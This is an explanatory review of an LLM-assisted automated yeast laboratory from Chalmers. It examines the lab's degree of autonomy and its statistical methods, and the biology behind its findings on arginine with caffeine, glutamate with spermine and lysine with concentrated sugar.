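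Before starting an experiment, the system can retrieve any relevant data already in the database, as it did for the ninth hypothesis. For other types of hypothesis or experiment, people would have to write new queries and new rules for converting the data. The researchers describe their additions to the vocabulary as pragmatic and did not formally evaluate them.

### What people did

People prepared the stock solutions and refilled supplies. They also made the reference samples for the mass spectrometer by hand, growing yeast overnight and extracting its metabolites in a water bath. They sometimes carried plates between machines, and they moved scripts and data between computers that had no network connection. They reviewed the safety of each plan before the robots carried it out.

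Of these tasks, only the safety review involves a decision about the experiment. Brunnsåker and colleagues write that the workflow needs no intellectual input from people "beyond defining the framework's scope and limitations". That exception is broad, because people selected the databases, decided which traits counted as testable, specified the form of the hypotheses, wrote the prompts and set the length of the run. They also split each hypothesis into two testable parts, one about the level of the amino acid and one about resistance. The researchers suggest that LLMs might do this in future, but did not test it. They appear to have done most of the biological interpretation in the article themselves, such as explaining why arginine and caffeine might interact, since they made little use of the mechanisms the LLM proposed.

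The article is thus clearer about which tasks people did than about how much work they did. It does not report how many hours people worked on each experiment, how often they had to step in or how many plans they rejected for safety reasons. Without these figures, nobody can compare the system's need for human help with that of another automated laboratory.

The researchers believe they could automate the remaining manual steps. More robots or a better laboratory layout could remove the need to move plates by hand, and more software agents could check plans against chemical safety databases, though they say these checks are still being developed. They would also need a program to coordinate the whole sequence before they could call the system "truly autonomous".

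### Was it a closed loop?

In the Chalmers announcement, Wik describes a "closed-loop AI laboratory" that makes discoveries with minimal human intervention. In a closed loop, the results of one experiment help determine the next without a person linking the two. Tiukova says in the announcement that the AI scientist can "iteratively refine its understanding based on new evidence".

Brunnsåker's 2025 thesis is more cautious. It describes the system's autonomy as limited and its use of feedback as insufficient, because the system "does not explicitly update its own models". For example, when extra arginine failed to protect yeast from lithium, the database recorded the failure, but the regression weight linking arginine to lithium stayed the same, as did the weight of every related link. The workflow in the later journal article has no step that would update these weights.

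King defines a self-driving laboratory as one that selects, carries out and analyses physical experiments by itself within a defined area. Automation qualifies only if the selection and interpretation of experiments form a closed feedback loop. Under King's definition, an AI scientist must also combine scientific knowledge with hypotheses and revise those hypotheses repeatedly, with "a specified degree of autonomy".

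The first seven experiments do not meet the condition for a self-driving laboratory, because the system had ranked their hypotheses in advance and no result changed which one was tested next. The aminoadipate experiment comes closer. The system analysed chemical measurements from an earlier test, and the resulting hypothesis went back to the start of the workflow and led to a new experiment, completing the loop once. Reusing the proline data was a smaller form of feedback, since it gave the researchers a reason not to run an experiment. By comparison, King's earlier robots, Adam and Eve, used feedback after every round of experiments.

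King's definition of an AI scientist is easier to satisfy because it allows any degree of autonomy, as long as the developers specify it. The yeast system combined all the required activities at least once, but a single revision is weak evidence that it can improve its hypotheses repeatedly. Despite its title, the first preprint, *Self-driven Biological Discovery through Automated Hypothesis Generation and Experimental Validation*, made a narrower claim in its abstract that fits the evidence better. It said that LLMs automate "parts of experimental design" within a range of hypotheses that the user defines.

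To use results in choosing the next experiment, the researchers could refit the regression after each one, or give the results to an LLM and let it propose the next test. The second option may depend on the model. In *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026) used 800 independently replicated experiments in which an LLM agent searched for interventions that change how cells look under a microscope. They found that agents learned from experimental feedback only if the underlying model was capable enough. The yeast study did not test whether GPT-4o was capable enough to do this.

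## How does a growth experiment show that two substances interact?

Arginine slightly reduces yeast growth by itself, so yeast with both arginine and caffeine should grow a little worse than yeast with caffeine alone, even if the two substances don't interact. To show an interaction, the researchers had to calculate the growth expected from the two separate effects and compare it with the growth they measured.

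### How much growth to expect

Suppose a stressor alone leaves yeast with 50% of its normal AUC, and a supplement alone leaves it with 90%. If neither substance changes how the other works, the supplement should reduce growth by the same fraction with or without the stressor. Yeast given both should then have 90% of 50%, or 45%, of its normal AUC. If it has only 30%, the substances do more harm together than expected, which is called synergy. If it has 60%, the supplement has relieved some of the stressor's harm.

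The observed growth divided by the expected growth gives the size of the interaction. For synergy, this is 30/45, or 0.67, so the interaction removes a third of the expected growth.

The researchers could have added the losses instead of multiplying what remains, and this choice can determine whether a small interaction counts as relief or synergy. The stressor reduces growth by 50 percentage points and the supplement by 10, so adding the losses would leave 40%. A culture with 42% would then show slight relief, whereas by multiplication it shows slight synergy. Geneticists usually multiply when they predict how yeast will grow without two of its genes, so the researchers' choice is conventional.

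*Self-driven Biological Discovery through Automated Hypothesis Generation and Experimental Validation* describes the effect of glutamate and spermine as "antagonistic", probably meaning that glutamate works against the yeast. The word more often means that one substance weakens the effect of another, so the researchers' later term, "synergistic", is clearer.

### The regression behind the percentages

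For each experiment, software fitted a regression that predicts the natural logarithm of a culture's AUC:

ln(AUC) = b₀ + b₁T + b₂s + b₃Ts + b₄N + b₅TN

T is 1 if the culture contains the stressor and 0 otherwise, s is the supplement's concentration in mM, and N is 1 if the culture contains the negative control. The coefficients b₁, b₂ and b₄ describe the effects of the stressor, the supplement and the control alone. The coefficient b₃ describes the interaction between supplement and stressor, and b₅ describes the interaction between control and stressor. Brunnsåker and colleagues leave b₅ out of their description of the model, but it appears in the labels of a results figure in Brunnsåker's thesis.

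This model adds the logarithms of the effects, which is the same as multiplying the effects themselves. In the invented example, the stressor contributes ln 0.5 = −0.693 and the supplement ln 0.9 = −0.105. Their sum is −0.799, the logarithm of 0.45. The logarithm of the observed 30% is −1.204, which is 0.405 lower. If the supplement's concentration was 5 mM, b₃ is −0.405 / 5 = −0.081.

A coefficient b corresponds to a percentage change of

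100 × (eᵇ − 1)

so −0.081 becomes −7.8% per mM. These percentages compound, like interest. Five steps of −7.8% multiply to 0.67, a reduction of 33%, not 39%. For increases the difference is larger: +10% per mM becomes +159% at 10 mM. The researchers give most supplement effects per mM but the control's effect for its whole dose, so a reader has to convert one of them before comparing the two. (Their graphs include a converted version.)

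The model also assumes that each additional millimole per litre has the same proportional effect, which the experiments could barely test. The caffeine experiment used 0, 0.1 and 5 mM arginine. The two lowest doses are almost the same, so the slope depends almost entirely on the 5 mM cultures and provides little evidence about the effect of 1 or 2 mM. The glutamate and spermine experiment, with 0, 5 and 10 mM, was a better test. Each experiment used only one dose of the stressor, so an interaction might be weaker or absent at another dose.

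A supplement can harm stressed yeast even when the interaction is positive. Suppose the stressor alone reduces growth to 50% of normal and a toxic supplement alone reduces it to 20%, so the expected growth with both is 10%. If the yeast reaches 15%, the interaction is +50%, but the stressed yeast would have reached 50% without the supplement. Whether the supplement benefits stressed yeast depends on b₃ combined with b₂, the supplement's effect by itself.

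### How resampling gives a p-value

Even if two substances do not interact, chance differences between wells will make b₃ slightly positive or negative. The researchers estimated this uncertainty with a bootstrap, in which software draws cultures at random from the experiment, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new data set is as large as the original. Some cultures appear two or three times in the new set, and more than a third do not appear at all. The software fits the regression to the new set and repeats the process 5,000 times.

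This gives 5,000 values for each coefficient. The 95% confidence interval covers the middle 95% of them, roughly from the 125th lowest to the 4,875th. The p-value depends on how many values fall on the opposite side of zero from the coefficient's estimate. In the usual calculation, if the estimate of b₃ is negative but 40 of the 5,000 values are positive, the p-value is 2 × 40/5,000 = 0.016. The researchers call an effect significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

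Standard formulas for p-values assume that errors follow a bell curve and are equally large in every group. This is doubtful here, because the logarithm magnifies errors in cultures that hardly grow. An error of 1 unit changes an AUC of 100 by 1% but an AUC of 5 by 20%. The researchers chose the bootstrap because it needs neither assumption.

### How the shape of a growth curve can mimic an interaction

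AUC can show an interaction even when a supplement has the same effect with and without the stressor. Suppose the supplement delays growth by one hour in both cases. An unstressed culture that has already used up its food loses one hour at its final density. If its AUC equals 12 hours at that density, the loss is 1/12, or about 8%. A stressed culture that is still doubling every three hours is always about 21% less dense than it would have been without the delay, so its AUC falls by about 21%. The regression would therefore show synergy of about 13%.

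The opposite error can occur when almost nothing grows. If a stressor leaves 10% of normal growth and a supplement leaves 20%, the expected growth with both is 2%. Dead cells and small errors in the background subtraction might keep the reading at 4%, and growth would then appear twice as high as expected in the regression. Brunnsåker and colleagues warn of such saturation effects in the aminoadipate experiment, where both substances were highly toxic.

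The negative control gives some protection against false interactions. A control amino acid that caused the same delay as the supplement, or was just as toxic, should produce a similar result, which would show that the effect was not specific to the supplement.

### Accumulation, resistance and specificity

The researchers evaluated each hypothesis by checking whether the compound accumulated inside the cells, whether resistance changed in the predicted direction, and whether the negative control behaved differently.

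To measure accumulation, the researchers compared the compound's level in cultures with and without the supplement. A dense culture yields more of every compound, so the software first adjusted for the amount of material in each sample. It calculated the ratio of each compound's level in the sample to its level in the reference samples, then divided all the sample's levels by the typical ratio. The researchers then compared the groups with a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks the measurements from lowest to highest and checks whether one group has more of the high ranks than chance would explain.

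This test included only cultures without the stressor, so a significant rise in arginine shows that unstressed cells accumulated it. Cells exposed to caffeine may have taken up less. In some experiments, resistance changed even though the supplement had not accumulated. Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest that the cells had converted it into something else, which caused the effect. The supplement could also have acted outside the cells, for instance by changing the acidity of the medium.

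A significant negative b₃ means that the supplement made yeast less resistant than expected, and a significant positive b₃ means that it made them more resistant. In the lithium experiment, arginine accumulated in the cells but had little effect on resistance, which is why resistance needs a separate test.

Specificity is harder to judge because the researchers give no numerical rule for it. In the caffeine experiment, the control also interacted significantly with the stressor, but the researchers still counted arginine's effect as specific because it was larger. It would be safest to test the difference between the two interactions directly, but the article describes no such test. Suppose a supplement has an interaction of −30% (confidence interval −45% to −10%) and the control has one of −20% (confidence interval −40% to +5%). Only the supplement's interaction is significant, but the intervals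 overlap so much that the two interactions may well be equal.

Each experiment also had only one control, which is a narrow basis for calling an effect specific. Alanine was the control in five of the eight experiments, and in two of those it lowered the level of the amino acid under study. A molecule of arginine contains four nitrogen atoms and a molecule of alanine only one, so 5 mM of arginine supplies four times as much nitrogen as the same dose of alanine. Two or three controls, chosen to match the supplement in different ways, would have made the comparison stronger.

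In the experiment with glutamate and formic acid, it is uncertain even which substance was the control. It is alanine in the journal article, but the figure in Brunnsåker's thesis gives arginine in most places and alanine in one.

The researchers also checked whether the groups on a plate differed in their overall chemistry. They trained a classifier to recognise a culture's group from its metabolites, and describe the separation as clear and the model as highly reliable. The thesis reports scores of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.62 for three experiments, where 1 is perfect and random guessing among eight equal-sized groups would score about 0.125. The treatments clearly changed the cells' chemistry, but the classifier also made many mistakes. That would be expected if some groups hardly differ, such as yeast with no arginine and yeast with 0.1 mM.

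### Ten cultures per group

Of the 976 mass spectrometry measurements, 336 were quality controls and 640 came from the experimental cultures. The 52 conditions in the data set involve 21 nutrient mixtures and eight treatments (the seven stressors and no stressor).

Brunnsåker and colleagues write that each plate allowed "up to 10" replicates per condition, and that each condition in the data set has "a minimum of 10". Both can be true, because the 640 cultures average exactly ten for each of the 64 groups. Since no group could have more than ten, every group must have had ten.

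"Up to 10" describes the cultures in one group on one plate, while "a minimum of 10" describes the cultures for one condition across the whole study. Untreated yeast, for example, was on all eight plates and had 80 cultures. The number of conditions supports this reading. There were 21 conditions without a stressor, one for each nutrient mixture. Each of the eight plates also had four groups with a stressor, or 32 in all, but formic acid without a supplement was on two plates and counts once. That makes 31 conditions with a stressor and 52 in total.

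These are the numbers of cultures the robots grew. The regressions may have used fewer, because the software removed outliers. It excluded any culture more than three median absolute deviations (MADs) from the median on any of the three growth measures it checked. The MAD is the median of the cultures' distances from their median. For the values 10, 11, 11, 12 and 17, the median is 11, the distances are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 6, and the MAD is 1. The software would exclude the culture with the value 17, which is six MADs from the median.

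An automatic rule prevents researchers from removing only the cultures that spoil a result, and the system reports each exclusion. But the rule may be strict. If measurements follow a bell curve, three MADs equal about two standard deviations, so about 4% of good cultures would fail each of the three checks. Some programs rescale the MAD, which reduces this to about 0.3%, but the article does not specify which version the group used. Removing good cultures understates how much cultures vary, which makes significance easier to reach.

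### Ten wells are not ten experiments

Each experiment had its own plate, so the researchers compared stressed and unstressed yeast on the same plate, and differences between plates could not be mistaken for an effect of the stressor. But the ten cultures in a group were grown on the same day, with the same stock solutions and presumably the same batch of medium. If someone had prepared the caffeine solution at the wrong strength, all the caffeine cultures would have had the same error.

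The main text describes no second run of any plate, and more wells cannot make up for this. Let r be the standard deviation of an effect from one run to the next, and w the standard deviation between wells. With P plates and n wells per plate, the uncertainty of the average effect is

√(r²/P + w²/(Pn))

Suppose r is 10 percentage points and w is 15. One plate with ten wells gives an uncertainty of 11.1 points. Using forty wells on that plate only reduces it to 10.3, but using four plates with ten wells each reduces it to 5.5. The bootstrap resamples wells from a single plate, so it measures only the uncertainty that comes from w, which is 4.7 points for ten wells. Its confidence interval would therefore be less than half as wide as it should be.

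Nobody knows how large r was in the yeast study, but there is reason to think it matters. In describing another yeast study that used Eve, Gower writes that batch cultures, which receive no fresh medium during the run, are very sensitive to small differences in starting conditions and procedure. The Chalmers data could provide a partial estimate of r, since untreated yeast grew on all eight plates and yeast with formic acid alone grew on two. The article does not report this comparison across plates.

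The main text mentions no replication by another laboratory. The headline of Wik's announcement says the AI scientist validated its discoveries, but this validation consists of the system's own tests. All of them used a single strain, and the article describes only one base medium, so it is unknown whether the interactions occur in other yeasts or in richer media.

### Could chance explain the significant results?

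A threshold of 0.05 lets through one false result in twenty when there is no real effect. In eight experiments without any real interaction, the chance of at least one significant b₃ would be

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34

or about one in three. Each experiment also tested the control's interaction, the separate effects and the accumulation of the compound, so the study had many more opportunities for a false positive. The main text names no correction for this.

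Chance is a poor explanation for the results as a whole, because six of the eight experiments had a significant interaction between supplement and stressor, and chance alone would produce 0.4 on average. Chance is a more serious possibility for the weaker results. The simplest correction for multiple tests, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it from 0.05 to 0.00625 for eight tests. The interactions of arginine with caffeine, glutamate with formic acid, and lysine with sucrose all have p-values below 0.001 and would remain significant. The interaction of glutamate with spermine, reported only as below 0.01, might. Those of glutamine with acetic acid and aminoadipate with formic acid, reported only as below 0.05, probably would not. Some of these might remain significant under a less strict correction, but checking would require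 the exact p-values.

### Open data and peer review

The researchers randomised the order of the samples, used fixed rules for outliers, and submitted the article to peer review. However, reviewers normally assess methods and reasoning and do not repeat the experiments.

The raw mass spectrometry files are publicly available in MassIVE, an online archive for such data, and the code is on GitHub. Brunnsåker and colleagues released 24 GB of material on Zenodo, a general archive for research data, with the preprint in September 2025 and have since added a newer version. Other researchers can therefore refit the regressions with a different outlier rule, add the losses instead of multiplying, or correct for the number of tests. Measuring how much an interaction varies from run to run would require new plates.

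## Which predictions held: arginine with caffeine, and glutamate with spermine?

Seven of the original hypotheses each had their own experiment, and the predictions from two of them held. Extra arginine made yeast less resistant to caffeine, and extra glutamate made it less resistant to spermine. Brunnsåker and colleagues call the first hypothesis consistent with the data, but the second only partially consistent, because glutamate did not accumulate in the cells.

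The table compares the two experiments, with doses from Brunnsåker's thesis. The interactions at the highest dose are calculated from the reported slopes.

| | Arginine with caffeine | Glutamate with spermine |
|---|---|---|
| Stressor | 5 mM caffeine | 1 mM spermine |
| Doses of the supplement | 0.1 and 5 mM | 5 and 10 mM |
| Supplement alone | −2.5% per mM | Small increase, not significant |
| Interaction | −19.0% per mM | −4.6% per mM |
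| Interaction at the highest dose | −65% | −38% |
| Alanine's interaction at the same dose | −31.6% | +45.5% |
| Did the supplement accumulate? | Yes | No |

### How much worse did arginine make caffeine?

Caffeine alone at 5 mM (about 1 gram per litre, roughly twice the strength of filter coffee) cut the AUC by 53.4%. Adding arginine cut growth by a further 19.0% per mM, beyond the small loss that arginine caused alone.

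At 5 mM, the dose of alanine in the control cultures, arginine's interaction with caffeine multiplies growth by 0.81⁵, or about 0.35, a reduction of 65%. Caffeine alone left 47% of normal growth and 5 mM arginine alone would leave 88%, so without an interaction the two together should leave 41%. The interaction lowers that estimate to about 14%.

Alanine also made caffeine more harmful, by 31.6%, so many amino acids may share some of arginine's effect. But arginine's interaction with caffeine left only about half as much growth as alanine's, so the researchers counted it as specific.

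Arginine's higher nitrogen content is a possible complication, because 5 mM arginine supplies as much nitrogen as 20 mM alanine. If alanine's effect came from its nitrogen and compounded with the dose, 20 mM alanine would reduce growth by 78%, more than arginine did. The medium already contained ammonium sulphate, so the added nitrogen probably made no great difference, but the experiment cannot rule out a larger effect.

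Arginine accumulated in unstressed cells at the higher dose (p < 0.01), so both parts of the tested prediction held. The original hypothesis was the reverse, that cells with less arginine resist caffeine better, and the evidence for that is weaker. In the lithium experiment, 5 mM alanine lowered arginine in unstressed cells. If low arginine protected yeast from caffeine, alanine might be expected to help cells in the caffeine experiment, but it harmed them. However, alanine may affect caffeine resistance in some other way that outweighs any benefit from lower arginine.

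### TORC1, the proposed link

Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest that arginine and caffeine probably interact through TORC1 (target of rapamycin complex 1), a group of proteins that matches a cell's growth to its food supply. Its core is a kinase, an enzyme that changes the activity of other proteins by attaching phosphate groups to them. According to *The Molecular Logic of Gtr1/2 and Pib2 Dependent TORC1 Regulation* (Cecil, Padilla and colleagues, 2025), TORC1 is active when nutrients are abundant, and it then stimulates the production of proteins, fats and the building blocks of DNA. When nutrients run short, its activity falls, and the cell starts to break down its own material and eventually stops growing.

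Rapamycin, the drug TORC1 is named after, inhibits the complex even when food is plentiful, and so does caffeine. Yeast that lacks parts found only in TORC1 is unusually sensitive to caffeine, and caffeine and rapamycin change the activity of many of the same genes. In *An mTOR inhibitor discovery system using drug-sensitized yeast*, 10 mM caffeine slowed the growth of ordinary yeast, and had a stronger effect on yeast without Tor1, a kinase in the complex. Changing a single amino acid in Tor1 made the yeast resistant.

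The link between TORC1 and caffeine resistance may also help explain the original correlation. *Experimental evolution of Saccharomyces cerevisiae for caffeine tolerance* reports that some yeast evolved to tolerate caffeine had lost the function of Sit4, Sky1 or Tip41, three proteins that act in TOR signalling. Deleting the gene for one of these proteins might cause both caffeine resistance and an unusual arginine level, since TORC1 influences amino acid metabolism. The yeast in the Chalmers experiment had all three genes, so their loss cannot explain how it responded to arginine.

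### Does TORC1 predict the right direction?

Arginine is a nutrient, and nutrients normally activate TORC1. If caffeine slows yeast by inhibiting TORC1, extra arginine should relieve some of the harm. The researchers observed the opposite and do not explain why.

There is good evidence that arginine activates TORC1 in yeast. In *The yeast H+-ATPase Pma1 promotes Rag/Gtr-dependent TORC1 activation*, Saliba, Evangelinos and colleagues (2018) grew yeast on proline, a poor nitrogen source that leaves TORC1 only moderately active, then added 0.5 mM arginine. Within minutes, two proteins that TORC1 controls carried more phosphate. Yeast without the two transport proteins that bring in arginine did not respond, but yeast that could not break arginine down still did, so the cells were responding to the uptake of arginine and did not need to use it as food.

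Saliba and colleagues traced the signal to protons, the hydrogen ions that enter the cell with an amino acid. Beta-alanine, which yeast cannot use as a nitrogen source, activated TORC1 in the same way. The response disappeared when they replaced yeast's main proton pump, Pma1, with a pump from a plant.

These findings may not apply directly to the Chalmers cultures, which had ammonium from the start. Saliba and colleagues describe earlier work in which any amino acid activated TORC1 in yeast grown on proline, but only briefly. Lasting activation required a good nitrogen source, such as glutamine or ammonium. TORC1 was therefore probably active in the Chalmers yeast before arginine was added, so arginine had less room to increase that activity over 20 hours. If any amino acid can activate TORC1, that activation would also not explain why arginine had a larger effect than alanine.

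According to *The Regulatory Role of Key Metabolites in the Control of Cell Signaling*, leucine and arginine are the preferred activators of the complex in mammals, while glutamine is the main activator in yeast. Human cells have a protein that detects arginine and passes the signal on, but yeast seems to lack it.

Brunnsåker and colleagues cite *Saccharomyces cerevisiae adapted to grow in the presence of low-dose rapamycin* (Dikicioglu, Dereli Eke and colleagues, 2018) for the link between arginine and TORC1. Dikicioglu and colleagues exposed yeast to rapamycin for long periods and found changes in its arginine metabolism. In some conditions, genes for making arginine were less active, and in one condition the cells contained more arginine. The study shows that inhibiting TORC1 can affect arginine, but it did not test whether added arginine changes how yeast responds to a TORC1 inhibitor.

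### How arginine could still do harm through TORC1

At least two explanations could reconcile TORC1 with the result, but the Chalmers experiments tested neither. One is that extra arginine might leave cells less prepared for caffeine's other effects, because active TORC1 suppresses stress resistance as well as promoting growth. *Pleiotropic Effects of Caffeine Leading to Chromosome Instability and Cytotoxicity* describes caffeine as relatively non-selective, disturbing the cell wall and inhibiting several enzymes. Arginine might also worsen one of these effects without involving TORC1.

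The other possibility is that caffeine increases the uptake of arginine. Active TORC1 restrains some of the transport proteins that bring nitrogen compounds into the cell. If caffeine lifts this restraint, stressed cells may take in more arginine than unstressed ones, along with more protons. The cell has to pump the protons out, which uses energy. The same would happen to some extent with alanine, which fits the harm alanine did.

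It would be easy to check the second idea first. The test for accumulation left out the stressed cultures, but the public data should show whether yeast grown with caffeine and arginine contained more arginine than yeast grown with arginine alone. A low level would count against the idea, but a high level would not prove it, because slow growth could also let arginine build up.

New experiments could test TORC1's role more directly. If arginine and caffeine interact through TORC1, arginine should also make rapamycin more harmful, and the interaction should shrink in yeast with a caffeine-resistant form of Tor1. Researchers could also measure the phosphate on proteins that TORC1 controls. They would need to measure more than one such protein, because Cecil and colleagues found that TORC1 has at least three signalling states, and measuring a single protein could make the intermediate state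 look like full activity. In that state, which they saw in yeast growing steadily on proline, TORC1 promotes growth while the cell's response to amino acid shortage stays on.

The current TORC1 explanation could account for protection by arginine as easily as for harm, so the direction of the observed effect gives it little support. TORC1 is still a reasonable place to look for a mechanism.

### Slower growth or greater toxicity?

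Brunnsåker and colleagues describe the result as an "enhancement of caffeine toxicity". That goes somewhat further than the AUC supports, because the AUC shows that the cultures grew less but not that more cells died.

The distinction matters for substances that inhibit TORC1. When Dikicioglu and colleagues put yeast straight into medium with rapamycin, it took more than twice as long as untreated yeast to start growing, and then about four times as long to double. Yet it reached a higher final density and survived several days longer. *Caffeine extends yeast lifespan by targeting TORC1* (2008) also reports that yeast lived longer with caffeine. Over a 20-hour run, a culture that was slow to start growing would have a very low AUC even if its cells were healthy.

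Arginine may therefore have killed cells, slowed their division or only delayed it. The growth curves could help distinguish a delay from slower division. Plating the cells afterwards and counting the colonies would show how many were still alive.

### What is spermine, and how does it harm yeast?

Spermine is a polyamine, a small molecule with several nitrogen-containing amine groups. It has four, and nearly all of them carry a positive charge inside a cell. Spermine therefore sticks to DNA, RNA and cell membranes, which are negatively charged. In moderate amounts, polyamines help stabilise these structures. Yeast makes its own spermine but can grow without it if it has the related compound spermidine.

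A little spermine is useful, but too much can displace magnesium from ribosomes, which build proteins and need magnesium to keep their shape. Breaking down spermine also produces hydrogen peroxide and a reactive aldehyde, both of which can damage the cell. The Chalmers experiment did not examine which of these effects slowed the yeast at 1 mM.

### Glutamate made spermine more harmful without accumulating

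Glutamate alone had no significant effect on growth, but with spermine it reduced growth by 4.6% per mM (p < 0.01). At 10 mM this compounds to a reduction of about 38%, clearly less than the effect of half that dose of arginine with caffeine.

According to the article's text, the cells did not contain more glutamate at the end of the run, although the results table marks the change as inconclusive. Resistance fell as predicted, but the first step in the hypothesis, that more glutamate in the medium would lead to more in the cell, failed. Brunnsåker and colleagues therefore suspect a downstream metabolite, a compound that the cells make from glutamate.

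Their suspicion is plausible because glutamate has many uses in the cell. Yeast makes it from ammonium and passes its nitrogen on to most other amino acids. It can also turn glutamate into glutamine, proline, arginine or glutathione. The cells might therefore quickly convert extra glutamate into other compounds, raising the levels of those compounds but not of glutamate itself. But glutamate could also have risen early and fallen before the measurement, or acted outside the cells, for instance by changing the uptake of spermine.

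Alanine, the control, provides some unexpected support for a role for glutamate itself. The glutamate supplement did not raise the glutamate level, but alanine lowered it in unstressed cells (p < 0.001). Alanine also improved growth with spermine by 45.5% relative to the separate effects of the two compounds (p < 0.05). This is consistent with the prediction, because if more glutamate makes yeast less resistant to spermine, less glutamate should make it more resistant.

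The support is limited because alanine may protect yeast for reasons unrelated to glutamate, and nobody reported the glutamate level in cells given both alanine and spermine. The evidence does show that alanine was not a neutral control here, because it changes the glutamate level.

### Does glutathione explain the result?

Brunnsåker and colleagues point out that several reactions in glutathione metabolism connect glutamate and spermine. They take this connection from KEGG, a database of metabolic maps. Glutathione is a small molecule that cells build from glutamate, cysteine and glycine, and use to neutralise peroxides and other reactive compounds.

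A shared map is weak evidence for an interaction in yeast, because KEGG's reference maps combine reactions from many organisms. The glutathione map includes polyamines partly because some parasites, the trypanosomes, join spermidine to glutathione to make a protective compound called trypanothione. Yeast is not known to make trypanothione. It does make both glutathione and spermine, but that alone doesn't show that one affects the other.

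The expected effect is in the wrong direction here too. If extra glutamate led to more glutathione, the cells should be better protected against the peroxide and aldehyde from spermine and should grow better. Extra glutamate may also not raise glutathione at all, since the supply of cysteine usually limits how much a cell can make. For glutathione to explain the harm, glutamate would have to lower its level or divert it from where the cell needs it, and the researchers report no evidence of either.

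Extra glutamate could instead do harm through polyamine production. Yeast can turn glutamate into ornithine, which it uses to make polyamines, so extra glutamate might add to spermine levels that are already too high. However, cells normally make fewer polyamines when they have plenty, so this effect would be small.

The existing data may narrow down the candidates. The software looked for metabolites from the Yeast9 model, which covers much more than the amino acids used as supplements. If the instrument detected glutathione, ornithine or spermidine reliably, anyone could check whether their levels changed with glutamate and whether those changes correlated with poorer growth in spermine. The researchers did a similar analysis for formic acid, which led them to aminoadipate, but they report no such analysis for spermine in the main text.

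### Antagonism, synergy or neither?

*Self-driven Biological Discovery through Automated Hypothesis Generation and Experimental Validation* used the word "antagonistic", which the revised preprint by Brunnsåker and colleagues changed to "synergistic". This was probably only a change of wording. The thesis does not settle the matter, because its summary groups both pairs under "synergistic or antagonistic growth inhibition effects" without distinguishing them. In the published article, both interactions are negative.

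"Synergistic" describes arginine and caffeine well, since each slows growth on its own. It fits glutamate less well, because glutamate did no measurable harm without spermine. Alanine was the antagonist in this experiment, in the usual sense of the word, because it weakened the effect of spermine. The journal article's abstract uses neither word and refers to "glutamate-induced growth inhibition in spermine-treated cells", which describes the glutamate result more exactly than either.

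### How new are the two findings?

In the abstract, Brunnsåker and colleagues list glutamate and spermine among their "novel interactions", but in the discussion they call the same pair "previously underexplored", which allows that others may have studied it before. They also describe the interaction between arginine and caffeine there as "previously uncharacterized". The main text describes no systematic search for earlier reports of either pair, so the claims of novelty rest largely on the researchers' knowledge of the field.

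Public data already contained parts of both findings. Anyone who combined the deletion strains' caffeine records with the 2016 amino acid measurements could have found the same correlation with arginine. The direct test in normal yeast is the new part.

The background on arginine and caffeine was especially well developed. Biologists already knew that caffeine inhibits TORC1 and that arginine can activate it, so a TORC1 researcher might have tried the combination and would probably have expected arginine to help. The opposite happened, which makes the result more interesting but also makes it more important to repeat the experiment, ideally in another laboratory.

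The case for glutamate and spermine is harder to judge because researchers have studied both compounds for decades, and an earlier experiment could have described the same effect in other terms, for example as a difference in spermine tolerance between two growth media. The finding is also less certain than the caffeine finding, because the effect is smaller, the statistical evidence is weaker and glutamate did not accumulate. If it is confirmed, the most useful next step would be to identify the compound responsible, since the experiment showed only that adding glutamate to the medium made spermine more harmful.

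## What did the tests show when predictions failed?

The other five original hypotheses failed their tests. In three experiments the supplement changed resistance in the opposite direction from the prediction, and in two it had little effect. In the table, a plus sign means stressed yeast grew better than expected from the separate effects of the two substances, and a minus sign means it grew worse. The figures for 10 mM are calculated from the slopes that Brunnsåker and colleagues report.

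| Supplement and stressor | Predicted | Interaction per mM | Interaction at 10 mM | Negative control | Did the supplement accumulate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lysine, 30% sucrose | Harm | +8.9% | +135% | Valine: +22.5% at 10 mM | Yes |
| Glutamate, formic acid | Harm | +9.5% | +148% | Alanine: +486% at 10 mM | No |
| Glutamine, acetic acid | Relief | −4.3% | −36% | Leucine: −36.9% at 10 mM | Article contradicts itself |
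| Arginine, lithium | Relief | Little effect | – | Alanine: −15.9% at 5 mM | Yes |
| Proline, lactic acid | Relief | Little effect | – | Alanine: −38.6% at 20 mM | Yes |

### Lysine protected yeast from concentrated sugar

Water crosses a cell's membrane much more easily than sugar does. If the liquid outside contains more dissolved molecules than the cell, water flows out, the cell shrinks and its growth slows. Yeast responds to this osmotic stress by making and storing glycerol, a small molecule that draws water back in.

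A 30% sucrose solution contains 300 grams, or about 0.88 moles, per litre, compared with 0.11 moles of glucose per litre in the ordinary medium. Yeast can split sucrose into glucose and fructose outside the cell, so the number of dissolved molecules may have risen further during the run. Biologists know more about how yeast copes with salt or sorbitol than with sugar, according to a 2011 study description on OmicsDI, a catalogue of biological data sets.

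The regression had linked poor resistance to 30% sucrose with high lysine, so extra lysine should have made the stress worse. It improved growth by 8.9% per mM (p < 0.001) relative to the separate effects of lysine and sucrose. Valine, the control, also helped, but much less. Lysine's extra nitrogen probably doesn't explain the difference. Lysine has two nitrogen atoms and valine has one, so 20 mM valine contains as much nitrogen as 10 mM lysine. If valine's effect compounded with the dose, 20 mM would give about +50%, still far below lysine's +135% at 10 mM.

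Lysine also accumulated in unstressed cells at the highest dose (p < 0.05). By the researchers' own criteria, the evidence for this interaction is stronger than for glutamate and spermine, where the supplement did not accumulate and the p-value was higher. The abstract mentions the spermine result but leaves out lysine. Nobody predicted the protection, so it needs a new experiment designed to test it. The main text gives no figure for lysine's effect on unstressed yeast, which readers would need to work out how much better the stressed cultures did in absolute terms.

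### Why might lysine protect the cells?

Lysine protects various organisms against freezing, oxidation, and heat combined with dryness, according to *High-Level Production of Lysine in the Yeast Saccharomyces cerevisiae*. Freezing and drying both draw water out of cells, as concentrated sugar does.

The link with oxidation has a known mechanism in yeast. Olin-Sandoval and colleagues reported in 2019 that yeast takes up far more lysine than it needs for growth, which it does not do with other amino acids. Cells that take up lysine don't have to make it, which saves NADPH, a compound that supplies electrons for many reactions. The cells can use this NADPH to keep more glutathione in its active form, which helps them tolerate oxidants. If concentrated sugar also causes oxidative damage, the same mechanism could explain why lysine helped more than valine, but the Chalmers experiment did not test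 this.

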